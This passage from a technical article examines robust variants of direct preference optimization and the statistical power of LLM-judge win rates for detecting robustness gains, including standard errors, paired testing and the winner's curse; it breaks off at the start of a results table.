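# Can LLM-judge win rates detect robustness gains from preference optimization?

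## Robust preference optimization and how its success is measured

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model. People, or models used in their place, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training then makes answers like the marked ones more probable. Some of these labels are mistakes, and the people who supplied them may not want what the model's eventual users want. Robust preference optimization methods are meant to limit the damage from either problem. Most of them modify the direct preference optimization (DPO) algorithm, and many papers that propose one support it with a win rate, which is how often a second language model, the judge, prefers the trained model's answers to some comparison answers. How strong this evidence is depends on what each method does to the training loss and on what the judge compares.

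### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The usual assumption about where the labels come from is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Every answer has a hidden numerical reward $r^*(x,y)$, and the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

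$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if one leads by 1, its chance is 73%. So even a labeller who fits the model perfectly will sometimes choose the answer with the lower reward.

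Before DPO, developers first fitted a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then trained the language model by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. The reinforcement-learning objective maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The solution has a known form: $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces answer $y$ and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

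$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. What remains contains only the two language models, and training can maximize the likelihood of the labels directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

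Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model in training, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset, and $\hat r$ for the implicit reward. The loss on a single pair is $\ell$, and $\nu = e^{-\ell}$ is the probability the model currently gives to the label. If the model gives both orderings of a pair equal probability, $\nu = 0.5$ and $\ell \approx 0.69$. A loss above this means the model's ordering contradicts the label.

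A pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to $1-\nu$, so the labels that the model most disagrees with get the most weight. This is sensible if the labels are right, but Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that it amplifies the error if a label is wrong. They also show that when a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is flipped at random, the best-fitting DPO model has preference probability $p^* + (1-2p^*)\eta$ instead of $p^*$. With 20% flips, for example, a true 90% preference becomes 74%. Random flips therefore weaken the preferences that an ideally trained DPO model learns but do not reverse them, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

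### What the robust variants change

Wrong labels seem to be common. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists half a dozen methods for handling them, and *PORT* (2026), which proposes another, cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the annotations in commonly used datasets contain errors. Other variants address preference shift, where the labels may be accurate but reflect the wrong population. *TPO* (2026) makes much the same distinction. The table gives the main losses, where $\ell$ is the DPO loss with the label as given, $\ell'$ is the loss with the label reversed, and $\varepsilon$ is the assumed flip rate.

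| Variant | Meant to guard against | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | Label noise | Average of $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell + \varepsilon\,\ell'$ |
| rDPO | Label noise | Average of $\big((1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\ell'\big)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ |
| ROPO | Label noise | Average of $\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\big(\ell + \alpha(1-\nu)\big)$, after dropping the highest-loss pairs |
| Dr. DPO | Label noise | $-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big]$ |
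| KLDPO | Preference shift | Weighted average of $\ell$, with weights proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$ |
| WDPO | Preference shift | Average of $\ell$, plus a penalty on how fast $\ell$ changes with the data |
| DPO-PRO | Uncertain preference probabilities | Average of $\hat p\,\ell_1 + (1-\hat p)\,\ell_{-1}$, with $\hat p$ the worst plausible preference probability |

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, allows for wrong labels by adding a small multiple of the loss for the reversed label to each pair's loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, argue that this biases the loss, and they replace the plus sign with a minus. If labels flip at rate $\varepsilon$, the average of the resulting rDPO loss over the random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Compared with DPO, rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to each pair's weight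 in the gradient, while cDPO subtracts $\varepsilon$. At an assumed flip rate of 10%, rDPO adds 0.125 and cDPO subtracts 0.1, on a scale where DPO's weight runs from 0 to 1. By Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds, rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many samples as DPO needs on clean data, which is a factor of 25 at a flip rate of 40%. It also requires the flip rate, which is unknown for real datasets, so in practice they tune it.

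ROPO does not use the flip rate. Its extra loss term gives a pair the most influence on training when the model is roughly undecided between the two responses, and less as the model disagrees more strongly with the label. At $\alpha = 14$, the setting Liang and colleagues use in their main experiments, a pair whose label the model completely disagrees with still has about a quarter of the peak influence. Partway through training, they also discard the 20% of pairs with the largest losses and add new pairs built from the model's own samples to compensate for the lost prompts.

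The methods for preference shift borrow from distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst-case loss over an ambiguity set, meaning all the data distributions within some distance of the training data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do this with two distances. KL divergence gives KLDPO, and Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another, gives WDPO. A KL set can only reweight the pairs in the dataset, while a Wasserstein set also admits nearby pairs that are not in it (*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Solving either problem exactly takes too much computation for a language model, so Xu and colleagues train on the approximations in the table.

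Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, consider ambiguity sets over whole datasets too pessimistic, because the worst case may consist of prompts and answers that hardly ever occur. Their DPO-PRO keeps the prompts and answers fixed and varies only the probability $q$ that the first answer is better. The worst-case probability then has a closed form, $\hat p = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$, kept between 0 and 1, where $\rho$ sets the size of the ambiguity set and the sign is whichever makes the loss larger. If $q = 0.7$, $\rho = 0.1$ and the model already favours the first answer, DPO-PRO trains it towards a preference of about 56% instead of 70%, which discourages overconfidence on doubtful pairs. With plain yes-or-no labels, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the square root is zero and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO.

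### Opposite treatments under one name

Dr. DPO and KLDPO are both called "distributionally robust", and both reweight the training pairs using weights derived from a KL ambiguity set, but they treat high-loss pairs in opposite ways. Dr. DPO weights a pair with loss $\ell$ in proportion to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$, which reduces the influence of high-loss pairs, while KLDPO uses $e^{\ell/\tau}$, which increases it.

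Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, had already put both treatments into one formula, well before DPO existed. Their tilted loss is

$$\frac{1}{t} \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t \ell_i}\Big)$$

and its gradient weights each of the $N$ examples in proportion to $e^{t\ell_i}$. As the tilt $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. A negative tilt suppresses outliers, and in the limit only the smallest loss counts. A positive tilt magnifies them, and in the limit only the largest counts. Dr. DPO is this formula with $t = -1/\beta'$. KLDPO's weights are the ones for $t = +1/\tau$.

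*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced Dr. DPO, whose objective picks the reweighting of the data that maximizes the log-likelihood of the labels, and so minimizes the loss. This is the best case in the ambiguity set, although the paper describes the method as optimizing against worst-case scenarios, a phrase that means something different elsewhere. Using the best case may well be the right way to handle bad labels.

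Their toy example shows how much the two treatments differ. It has one correctly labelled pair with a log-likelihood of -0.1 and one pair with a flipped label and a log-likelihood of -1.0, so the losses are 0.1 and 1.0. The weights below have a mean of 1.

| Weighting | Pair with loss 0.1 | Pair with loss 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 0.1$ | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | 1.42 | 0.58 |
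| KLDPO, $\tau = 1$ | 0.58 | 1.42 |
| KLDPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Wu and colleagues work the example at $\beta' = 0.1$, where the flipped pair gets almost no weight. At their recommended default of $\beta' = 1$, the effect is much milder. These weights multiply the pull that each pair already has under DPO, which is 0.10 for the correct pair and 0.63 for the flipped one. The flipped pair therefore pulls 6.6 times as hard as the correct one under plain DPO, 2.7 times as hard under Dr. DPO at its default, and 16 times as hard under KLDPO with $\tau = 1$. Xu and colleagues set $\tau$ between 0.005 and 0.1 in their main language-model experiments, which makes the weights even more uneven.

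The right treatment depends on why the second pair has a high loss, which can't be determined from the loss alone. The label may be an error, or it may reflect the real preference of a group that is rare in the training data but common among users. In the latter case, Dr. DPO downweights the evidence that a shift-robust method needs. Liang and colleagues recognize this risk in their own method, ROPO. Used alone, ROPO's extra loss term drives the model to treat a 60% preference as a certainty, and they keep some of the ordinary DPO loss partly to avoid discrimination against minorities. Upweighting has the opposite weakness, since the worst-case distribution in a KL set may consist largely of mislabeled pairs.

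Discounting high-loss pairs also assumes that the model orders most pairs correctly, which is easier to satisfy when labels are flipped at random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) introduces a newer variant that also discounts suspicious pairs, and adds a harder test that flips labels according to answer length, so that shorter answers tend to win. A model that learns this rule will assign high losses to some of the correct labels. Success under random flips is therefore weak evidence of robustness to systematic errors and no evidence of robustness to preference shift.

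### From test prompts to a win rate

The judging procedure has changed little since Rafailov and colleagues used it for DPO. Experimenters take prompts held out of training, such as single-turn questions from the test split of Anthropic HH, a public dataset of about 170,000 conversations with preference labels. The trained model answers each prompt. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, affects the score, so Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1.

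The judge then compares each answer with a second one. Rafailov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both use the preferred answer in the HH dataset. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, Liang and colleagues use the output of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The judge, GPT-4 in these papers, receives the prompt and both answers and is asked which answer is better. Judges can favour an answer for its position, so Kim and colleagues, whose judge is the smaller GPT-4o-mini, randomize the order. This stops the bias from systematically helping one side, though it can still affect individual verdicts.

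The wording of the judge's prompt can also change the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries from DPO with those from a model trained by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). When the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better, DPO won 47% of the time. When it also asked which was more concise, DPO won 54%.

Each verdict is a win, a loss or, if the instruction allows it, a tie. Liang and colleagues count a tie as half a win:

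$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

With 240 wins, 40 ties and 220 losses on 500 prompts, the win rate is 52%. Papers do not always use the term this way. Kim and colleagues also report a "win rate" that is the share of prompts on which a reward model, rather than an LLM judge, scores the generated answer above the dataset's preferred one.

A win rate against a fixed answer differs from a head-to-head win rate, in which the opponent is another trained model. Suppose DPO scores 50% against the dataset's preferred answers and a robust variant scores 55%. The judge would not necessarily prefer the variant's answer to DPO's 55% of the time, because it never compared the two. If each model has a single Bradley-Terry strength, the head-to-head odds are the ratio of the two models' odds against the common opponent. In Rafailov and colleagues'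 summarization test, DPO won about 61% against human-written summaries and PPO 57%, which predicts a head-to-head rate of 54% for DPO. GPT-4 with the concise prompt also preferred DPO 54% of the time when it compared the two directly, although DPO's sampling temperature differed slightly between the two tests. The agreement could be luck, because judges may not be consistent across opponents and a single strength per model ignores how the models differ from prompt to prompt.

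The gap between two models' win rates also depends on the strength of their shared opponent. By the same conversion, a model with a 55% win rate against that opponent would beat a model with a 50% win rate in 55% of head-to-head comparisons, but a model at 90% would beat one at 80% in 69% of them. Good models therefore score close together near the top of the scale when the opponent is weak, and a gap of a given number of points does not mean the same thing on every benchmark.

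### What counts as a robustness gain

A method is robust to noise if noise costs it little. Measuring this takes at least two training runs of the same method, one on the original labels and one on labels with added flips, and the same two runs of plain DPO for comparison. Let $R$ be the win rate of the robust variant and $D$ that of DPO, both against the same fixed answers. The robustness gain is a difference of differences:

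$$G = (R_{\text{noise}} - D_{\text{noise}}) - (R_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{clean}})$$

This can be rearranged as $(D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{noise}}) - (R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{noise}})$, the points DPO loses to noise minus the points the variant loses. With head-to-head judging, the equivalent is the variant's win rate over DPO under noise minus its win rate over DPO on clean data. For preference shift, the training labels stay the same and the standard of judgement changes, so the "noise" terms become scores under the new preferences.

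Papers often stress only the first bracket, which shows that the variant beats DPO under noise. A variant can do this without being any more robust than DPO. Suppose the variant scores 60% on clean data and 52% under noise, while DPO scores 55% and 47%. The variant leads by 5 points under noise, but both methods have lost 8 points, so $G$ is zero and the variant is better but no more robust. This can easily happen by accident, because changing the loss also changes how far each training step moves the model. Chowdhury and colleagues note that rDPO's updates are more aggressive than DPO's. If the usual learning rate happens to be too low for DPO, rDPO will look better with or without noise.

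A convincing result needs both a positive $G$ and a higher win rate under noise, because a method can get a positive $G$ by learning little from its data. The model from before preference training is perfectly robust to label noise because it was not trained on any preference labels, and a variant that learns little will come close to that. In Kim and colleagues' tests on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, DPO-PRO at its most cautious setting trailed DPO by 3.4 points on clean data and led by 1.0 under the heaviest noise. Its robustness gain is therefore 4.4 points, of which 3.4 come from its worse result on clean data. The heaviest noise was also a strange test, because it replaced each preference probability with a mixture that put 60% of the weight on the reversed preference. The training signal then weakly favored the wrong responses, so learning less from it was an advantage.

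Subtracting the clean lead may remove some real robustness, because the "clean" data are only the original data. Wu and colleagues take Dr. DPO's lead there as a sign that the original labels contain noise of their own. Such noise would also narrow the difference between the two conditions. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, flipping 40% of all labels at random brings the total to 45%, so the experiment compares 25% noise with 45% rather than 0% with 40%. But a lead on the original data could equally come from better tuning, and win rates on that data cannot separate the two explanations. Separating them would take labels of known quality, which Chowdhury and colleagues built from film reviews by using a sentiment classifier as the true reward and keeping only the pairs whose rewards differed clearly. Few open-ended tasks offer anything like that, so for chat models $G$ measures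 robustness to the noise that the experimenters add.

With label noise, $G$ also combines the win rates of four separately trained models, and the error in each win rate carries over into $G$.

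## How small a difference a win rate can resolve

A win rate is measured on a limited set of test prompts, and a different set would have given a somewhat different figure. This variation limits how small a gain a benchmark can detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard statistics for language-model tests, treating the test prompts as a random sample from all the prompts the experimenters might have used. The same formulas work for win rates if each verdict counts as a score. They assume that the judge always prefers the better answer. Real judges make mistakes, so the resulting figures are best cases.

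### From one win rate to a robustness gain

A win rate averages the scores of $n$ verdicts, with a tie worth half a win, and the variance of an average of independent scores is the variance of one score divided by $n$. If there are no ties and the model wins with probability $p$, one score has variance $p(1-p)$, so the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a win rate near 50%, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so its standard error is 1.8 percentage points and its 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either way. MT-Bench has 80 questions, so its standard error is 5.6 points.

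Both figures are slightly too high. If a fifth of the verdicts are ties, the standard error falls by about a tenth. AlpacaEval's win rate is the average of the judge's probabilities that the model's answer is better, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. Probabilities vary less than all-or-nothing verdicts with the same average, so 1.8 points is an upper bound.

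Now compare a robust variant with DPO, each tested on its own set of prompts. The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_R^2 + \text{SE}_D^2}$$

On AlpacaEval, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points. A measured difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference is exactly that large, the measured one will fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable difference is therefore 2.8 standard errors, or 7 points on AlpacaEval and 22 points on MT-Bench.

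Experimenters can do better by giving both models the same prompts. If the comparison answer to some prompt is poor, both models will probably beat it, and this shared luck cancels when one win rate is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two models' scores across prompts,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_R^2 + \text{SE}_D^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_R\,\text{SE}_D}$$

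At $\rho = 0.5$ this is 1.8 points on AlpacaEval, and the minimum detectable difference is 5 points. The calculation requires the judge's verdict on each prompt, so a reader who has only two published win rates has to guess $\rho$ or use the unpaired formula.

A head-to-head test checks whether the win rate differs from 50%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the number of decisive verdicts needed as $n = (1.96+0.84)^2/(4\delta^2)$, where $\delta$ is the distance from 50%. Detecting a distance of 2 points takes about 4,900 verdicts. Detecting a 2-point difference on separate prompts takes about 9,800 per model.

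When there are ties, a quick check is to divide wins minus losses by the square root of wins plus losses. If the earlier example of 240 wins, 40 ties and 220 losses came from a head-to-head test, this gives $20/\sqrt{460} = 0.93$, well below 1.96. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about a third of the time.

The robustness gain $G$ combines four win rates. If their errors are independent, the variance of $G$ is four times that of one win rate, and its standard error on AlpacaEval is 3.5 points. The minimum detectable gain is then 10 points. If all four models answer the same prompts and the errors in every pair of win rates have correlation $\rho$, the standard error of $G$ is $2\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times that of one win rate. At $\rho = 0.5$, this lowers the minimum detectable gain to 7 points.

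| Comparison near 50% | 80 prompts | 500 prompts | 805 prompts | Prompts needed for 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, separate prompts | 22 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 9,800 per model |
| Two models, same prompts, $\rho = 0.5$ | 16 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4,900 |
| Two models, head-to-head | 16 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4,900 |
| Robustness gain, separate prompts | 31 | 12.5 | 9.9 | 19,600 per model |
| Robustness gain, same prompts, $\rho = 0.5$ | 22 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 9,800 |

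The middle columns give the minimum detectable difference in points. Halving it takes four times as many prompts. A robustness gain always needs more prompts than a simple lead of the same size, which may be one reason researchers prefer to stress the lead.

### Noise from prompts and noise from answers

A model that answers the same prompt twice usually gives two different answers, and the judge may prefer only one of them to the comparison answer. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a fresh answer to prompt $i$ wins. The variance of one verdict $v$ then splits into two parts:

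$$\text{Var}(v) = \text{Var}(p_i) + \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]$$

$\text{Var}(p_i)$ is noise from the choice of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$ is noise from the sampled answers. Sampling $K$ answers per prompt and averaging their scores divides only the answer noise by $K$. Pairing removes the prompt noise that two models share, but it doesn't remove the answer noise because each model samples its answers independently. The two methods therefore work best when combined.

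Miller's example assumes that the $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The prompt noise is then 1/12 and the answer noise 1/6, so two-thirds of the variance comes from sampling. For two models tested on the same 198 questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between their $p_i$, Miller calculates that ten answers per question instead of one cut the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The improvement should be a little larger. Those assumptions imply a paired prompt variance of 1/12 rather than the 1/9 in the article, and the correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8.)

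*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured prompt noise and answer noise on real benchmarks, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of a single model's score. The paired formula gives this result at $\rho = 0.5$, so 0.5 is a reasonable default. Answer noise was typically larger than the prompt noise left after pairing.

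On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing or repeated sampling. Using either method reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. These thresholds are 1.96 standard errors, so the minimum detectable differences are about 1.4 times as large. Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. A paired analysis showed a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each problem's scores over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

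All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang leaves open whether the patterns hold elsewhere. The value $\rho = 0.5$ may not carry over to judge verdicts, because it requires many prompts on which the outcome is nearly certain, and a comparison between two decent answers may often be close to a toss-up. If the $p_i$ are spread evenly, as in Miller's example, the correlation between single verdicts can't exceed 1/3, even when the two models have identical chances on every prompt. AlpacaEval's minimum detectable difference would then be at least 5.7 points.

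But in that case repeated sampling would help more. For two fine-tuned versions of one model, with evenly spread $p_i$ that correlate at 0.9, the minimum detectable difference on AlpacaEval falls from 5.8 points with one answer per prompt to 2.2 with ten. This is the cheapest large improvement for anyone who already has the trained models, but it only shows which of those two models is better. Another training run of the same recipe could give a different result.

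Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get rid of answer noise. At temperature zero, a prompt that a model would win 60% of the time becomes a certain win or a certain loss. In a simple version of the evenly spread example, this triples the prompt noise from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling answers can't reduce it.

Ten answers to each of 80 questions also give a less precise win rate than one answer to each of 800 questions, because answers to the same question share its difficulty. Prompts that come in related groups have the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

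### Sample sizes on real leaderboards

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked whether public benchmarks are large enough for the gaps that their leaderboards display. The required number of shared questions is

$$N^* = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the gap and $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the question-by-question difference between the two models' scores. Kotawala calls a gap resolved if the benchmark has at least $N^*$ questions, which means that the gap is at least 2.8 standard errors.

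The main test compared five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in pairs on four benchmarks, for a total of 40 comparisons. Eleven were unresolved, made up of all seven gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points. All the larger gaps were resolved. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved, or six after correcting for questions on the same subject. Most of these benchmarks are much larger than the prompt sets in papers on robust DPO.

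Pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15, close to the theoretical $1/(1-\rho)$. The typical correlation was therefore just above 0.5, in line with Wang's rule. The reduction was much larger for some pairs, such as the models ranked second and third on MMLU-Pro. They were 1.7 points apart with a correlation of 0.93, and fewer than 800 questions would have been enough to separate them. DPO and a robust variant trained on the same data might be that similar, but a correlation this high requires very little answer noise, which is unlikely with one sampled answer per prompt.

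It is also easy to plan for too few questions. Comparing models at 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3 requires 1,028 questions. Kotawala shows that a natural shortcut gives 515 with three common tools. The shortcut multiplies the output of a standard calculator for unpaired tests by $1-\rho$, which leaves out the variance of one of the two models.

Lee's data are human preferences, which are closer to judge verdicts. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 decisive votes. Six were within 10 points of an even split, and the median pair among those six was 7.2 points from even, which would take about 500 votes to detect with 90% probability. On MT-Bench, three of 15 pairs were this close, and their median of 3.7 points would take about 1,900 votes. These pairs were different chatbots, and two versions of one model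 trained with slightly different losses will often be even closer. Lee also proves that if a difference is small and spread across all kinds of prompts, choosing more carefully which prompts to collect votes on can't improve detection by much.

### Giving both models the same luck

Coupled generation can cancel some of the answer noise as well. A language model picks each token, a word or part of a word, by combining its probabilities with random numbers. In coupled generation, both models use the same random numbers, so similar models tend to pick the same tokens. This changes how their answers are paired but not the distribution of either model's answers.

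Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tested this on benchmarks with correct answers. On college computer science questions, comparing Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters with the same accuracy took 40% fewer samples with coupling. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

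In their pairwise comparisons, coupling changed both the win rates and the ranking. Six Llama models, three of them compressed versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, answered 500 questions from real users with ten random seeds each. GPT-4o compared the answers and could declare a tie. Coupling produced more ties, 24% more between the 8-billion model and its 8-bit version, and lowered the win rates. With independent sampling, these two models shared first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With coupling, they scored 36.7% and 35.6%, and the uncompressed model ranked first alone.

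So coupling can change what a head-to-head win rate measures, partly because these win rates give no credit for ties. In the simplest case that Corvelo Benz and colleagues analyse, with one good and one bad possible answer, wins minus losses is the same with or without coupling, so a win rate that counts ties as half would not change. This is not guaranteed with more than two levels of quality. Coupling also leaves both expected win rates unchanged if the judge compares each model with the same fixed answers, as in most papers on robust DPO, because each verdict then depends on only one model's answer. In that case, coupling can affect only the noise in the difference between the win rates.

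The savings may be smaller for long answers, because two texts soon diverge after their first different token. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with three later checkpoints from reinforcement learning, using 128 prompts, 16 answers per prompt and a judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10. Sharing random numbers reduced the answer-sampling error to 0.83–0.88 times its usual size. A method that reuses the original model's whole answer as often as the probabilities allow reduced it to 0.72–0.77 times, which saves roughly 40% to 50% of the samples, well short of 75%. Neither method reduces the noise from the choice of prompts.

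Both models should use the same random seed on a given prompt, but the seed should differ between prompts. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test in which every question in a pass used one seed. This pushed answers throughout the pass towards the same letters, and each letter's share of the answers varied between passes almost 12 times as much as chance would predict. The number of correct answers did not vary more than usual, but sharing a seed means that prompts are no longer guaranteed to be independent, as the usual formulas assume.

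### Picking the best of many scores

These formulas apply to a comparison that the experimenters fixed in advance. But experimenters often try several settings and checkpoints and report the best score, which is usually partly due to luck.

Suppose a team tries ten versions of a robust variant on AlpacaEval, and none of them is really any better than DPO. Each win rate has a standard error of 1.76 points. If the correlation between any two models is 0.5, half of the variance is common to all of them and cancels in comparisons, which leaves each model with an individual error of $1.76 \times \sqrt{0.5} = 1.25$ points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best version will therefore beat DPO by

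$$1.54 \times 1.25 \approx 1.9 \text{ points}$$

on average, although there is nothing to find. If the team tests this lead as if it had tried only one version, the chance of a significant result in the variant's favour is about 14% instead of 2.5%.

Trying as many settings for DPO as for the variant would remove the bias on average, but robust variants usually have an extra setting, such as the assumed flip rate in rDPO or $\beta'$ in Dr. DPO. If a team tries three values of $\beta$ for DPO and combines each with three values of the extra setting for the variant, the variant gets nine attempts while DPO gets three, and it gains about 0.8 points from the extra attempts alone. Selection can also bias the robustness gain $G$. If the team picks the version that scores best under noise and then uses that version's clean score, selection inflates only the noisy score, and $G$ is too high by the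 full amount of that inflation.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect, known as the winner's curse, at between 0.09 and 3.86 points for the top models on 14 public benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2. On SWE-bench Verified it was 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than that. They tested their correction for the effect by ranking the models on half of the questions and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The same mechanism applies when a paper reports the best of several settings, although a typical paper has far fewer settings than these leaderboards had entries.

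The simplest remedy is to choose the version on one set of prompts and report its score on another. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends doing this over many random splits and averaging the results. In the paper's tests, reporting the winner's score on the same data used to pick it was too optimistic and could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. Splitting leaves fewer prompts for the final score. Using half of AlpacaEval raises the standard error of a win rate from 1.8 to 2.5 points, so a separate set of prompts for tuning is better.

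Even without held-out prompts, one can shrink the winner's lead to account for noise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) multiplies the winner's lead over the average candidate by the share of the variance between candidates that noise doesn't explain. In the example, noise alone gives the ten scores a variance of about 1.6. If their observed variance is 4, the winner keeps about 60% of its lead, and if it is 1.6 or less, it keeps none.

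Reporting every comparison is more honest, but some will still be significant by chance. A paper with four methods, two datasets and five flip rates has 40 win rates. Kotawala calculates that a standard correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample size by 2.11.

### What a non-significant result means

Given these numbers, most tests of a small real gain will not reach significance. If a variant truly leads DPO by 2 points, a paired test on AlpacaEval with $\rho = 0.5$ has about a 20% chance of a significant result. If the true robustness gain is 2 points and the four errors are independent, the chance is 9%, not much above the 5% false-alarm rate. Lee concludes that inconclusive preference tests often result from too few judgments rather than from equally good models.

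The confidence interval is more informative than whether the result is significant. An estimated robustness gain of 1 point on AlpacaEval, again assuming independent errors, has a 95% interval from about -6 to +8 points. That range includes no gain, a gain larger than most papers claim, and a real loss of robustness. Showing that a gain is negligible requires the whole interval to lie close to zero, and ruling out a 2-point gain takes slightly more prompts than detecting a gain of that size.

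Significant results from small tests can exaggerate the gain. In the same setting, an estimate of $G$ must reach 6.9 points to be significant, so if the true gain is 2 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 3.4 times the true gain.

Five independent tests that each find a lead of one standard error are unconvincing individually, but together they give a combined lead of 2.2 standard errors, which is significant. This holds only if those five are all the tests that anyone ran, which is not the case for papers that report their best settings.

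## Win rates reported in label-noise experiments

The papers that introduced Dr. DPO, DPO-PRO, ROPO and rDPO all use an LLM judge to compare their method with DPO, although the rDPO paper adds no flipped labels in its judged test. *The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024) tests cDPO and reports a negative result. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) introduces CNRPO, a method for labels with a systematic error, such as a preference for longer answers.

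| Method | Model | Training data | Share of wrong labels added | Judge | Test prompts | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
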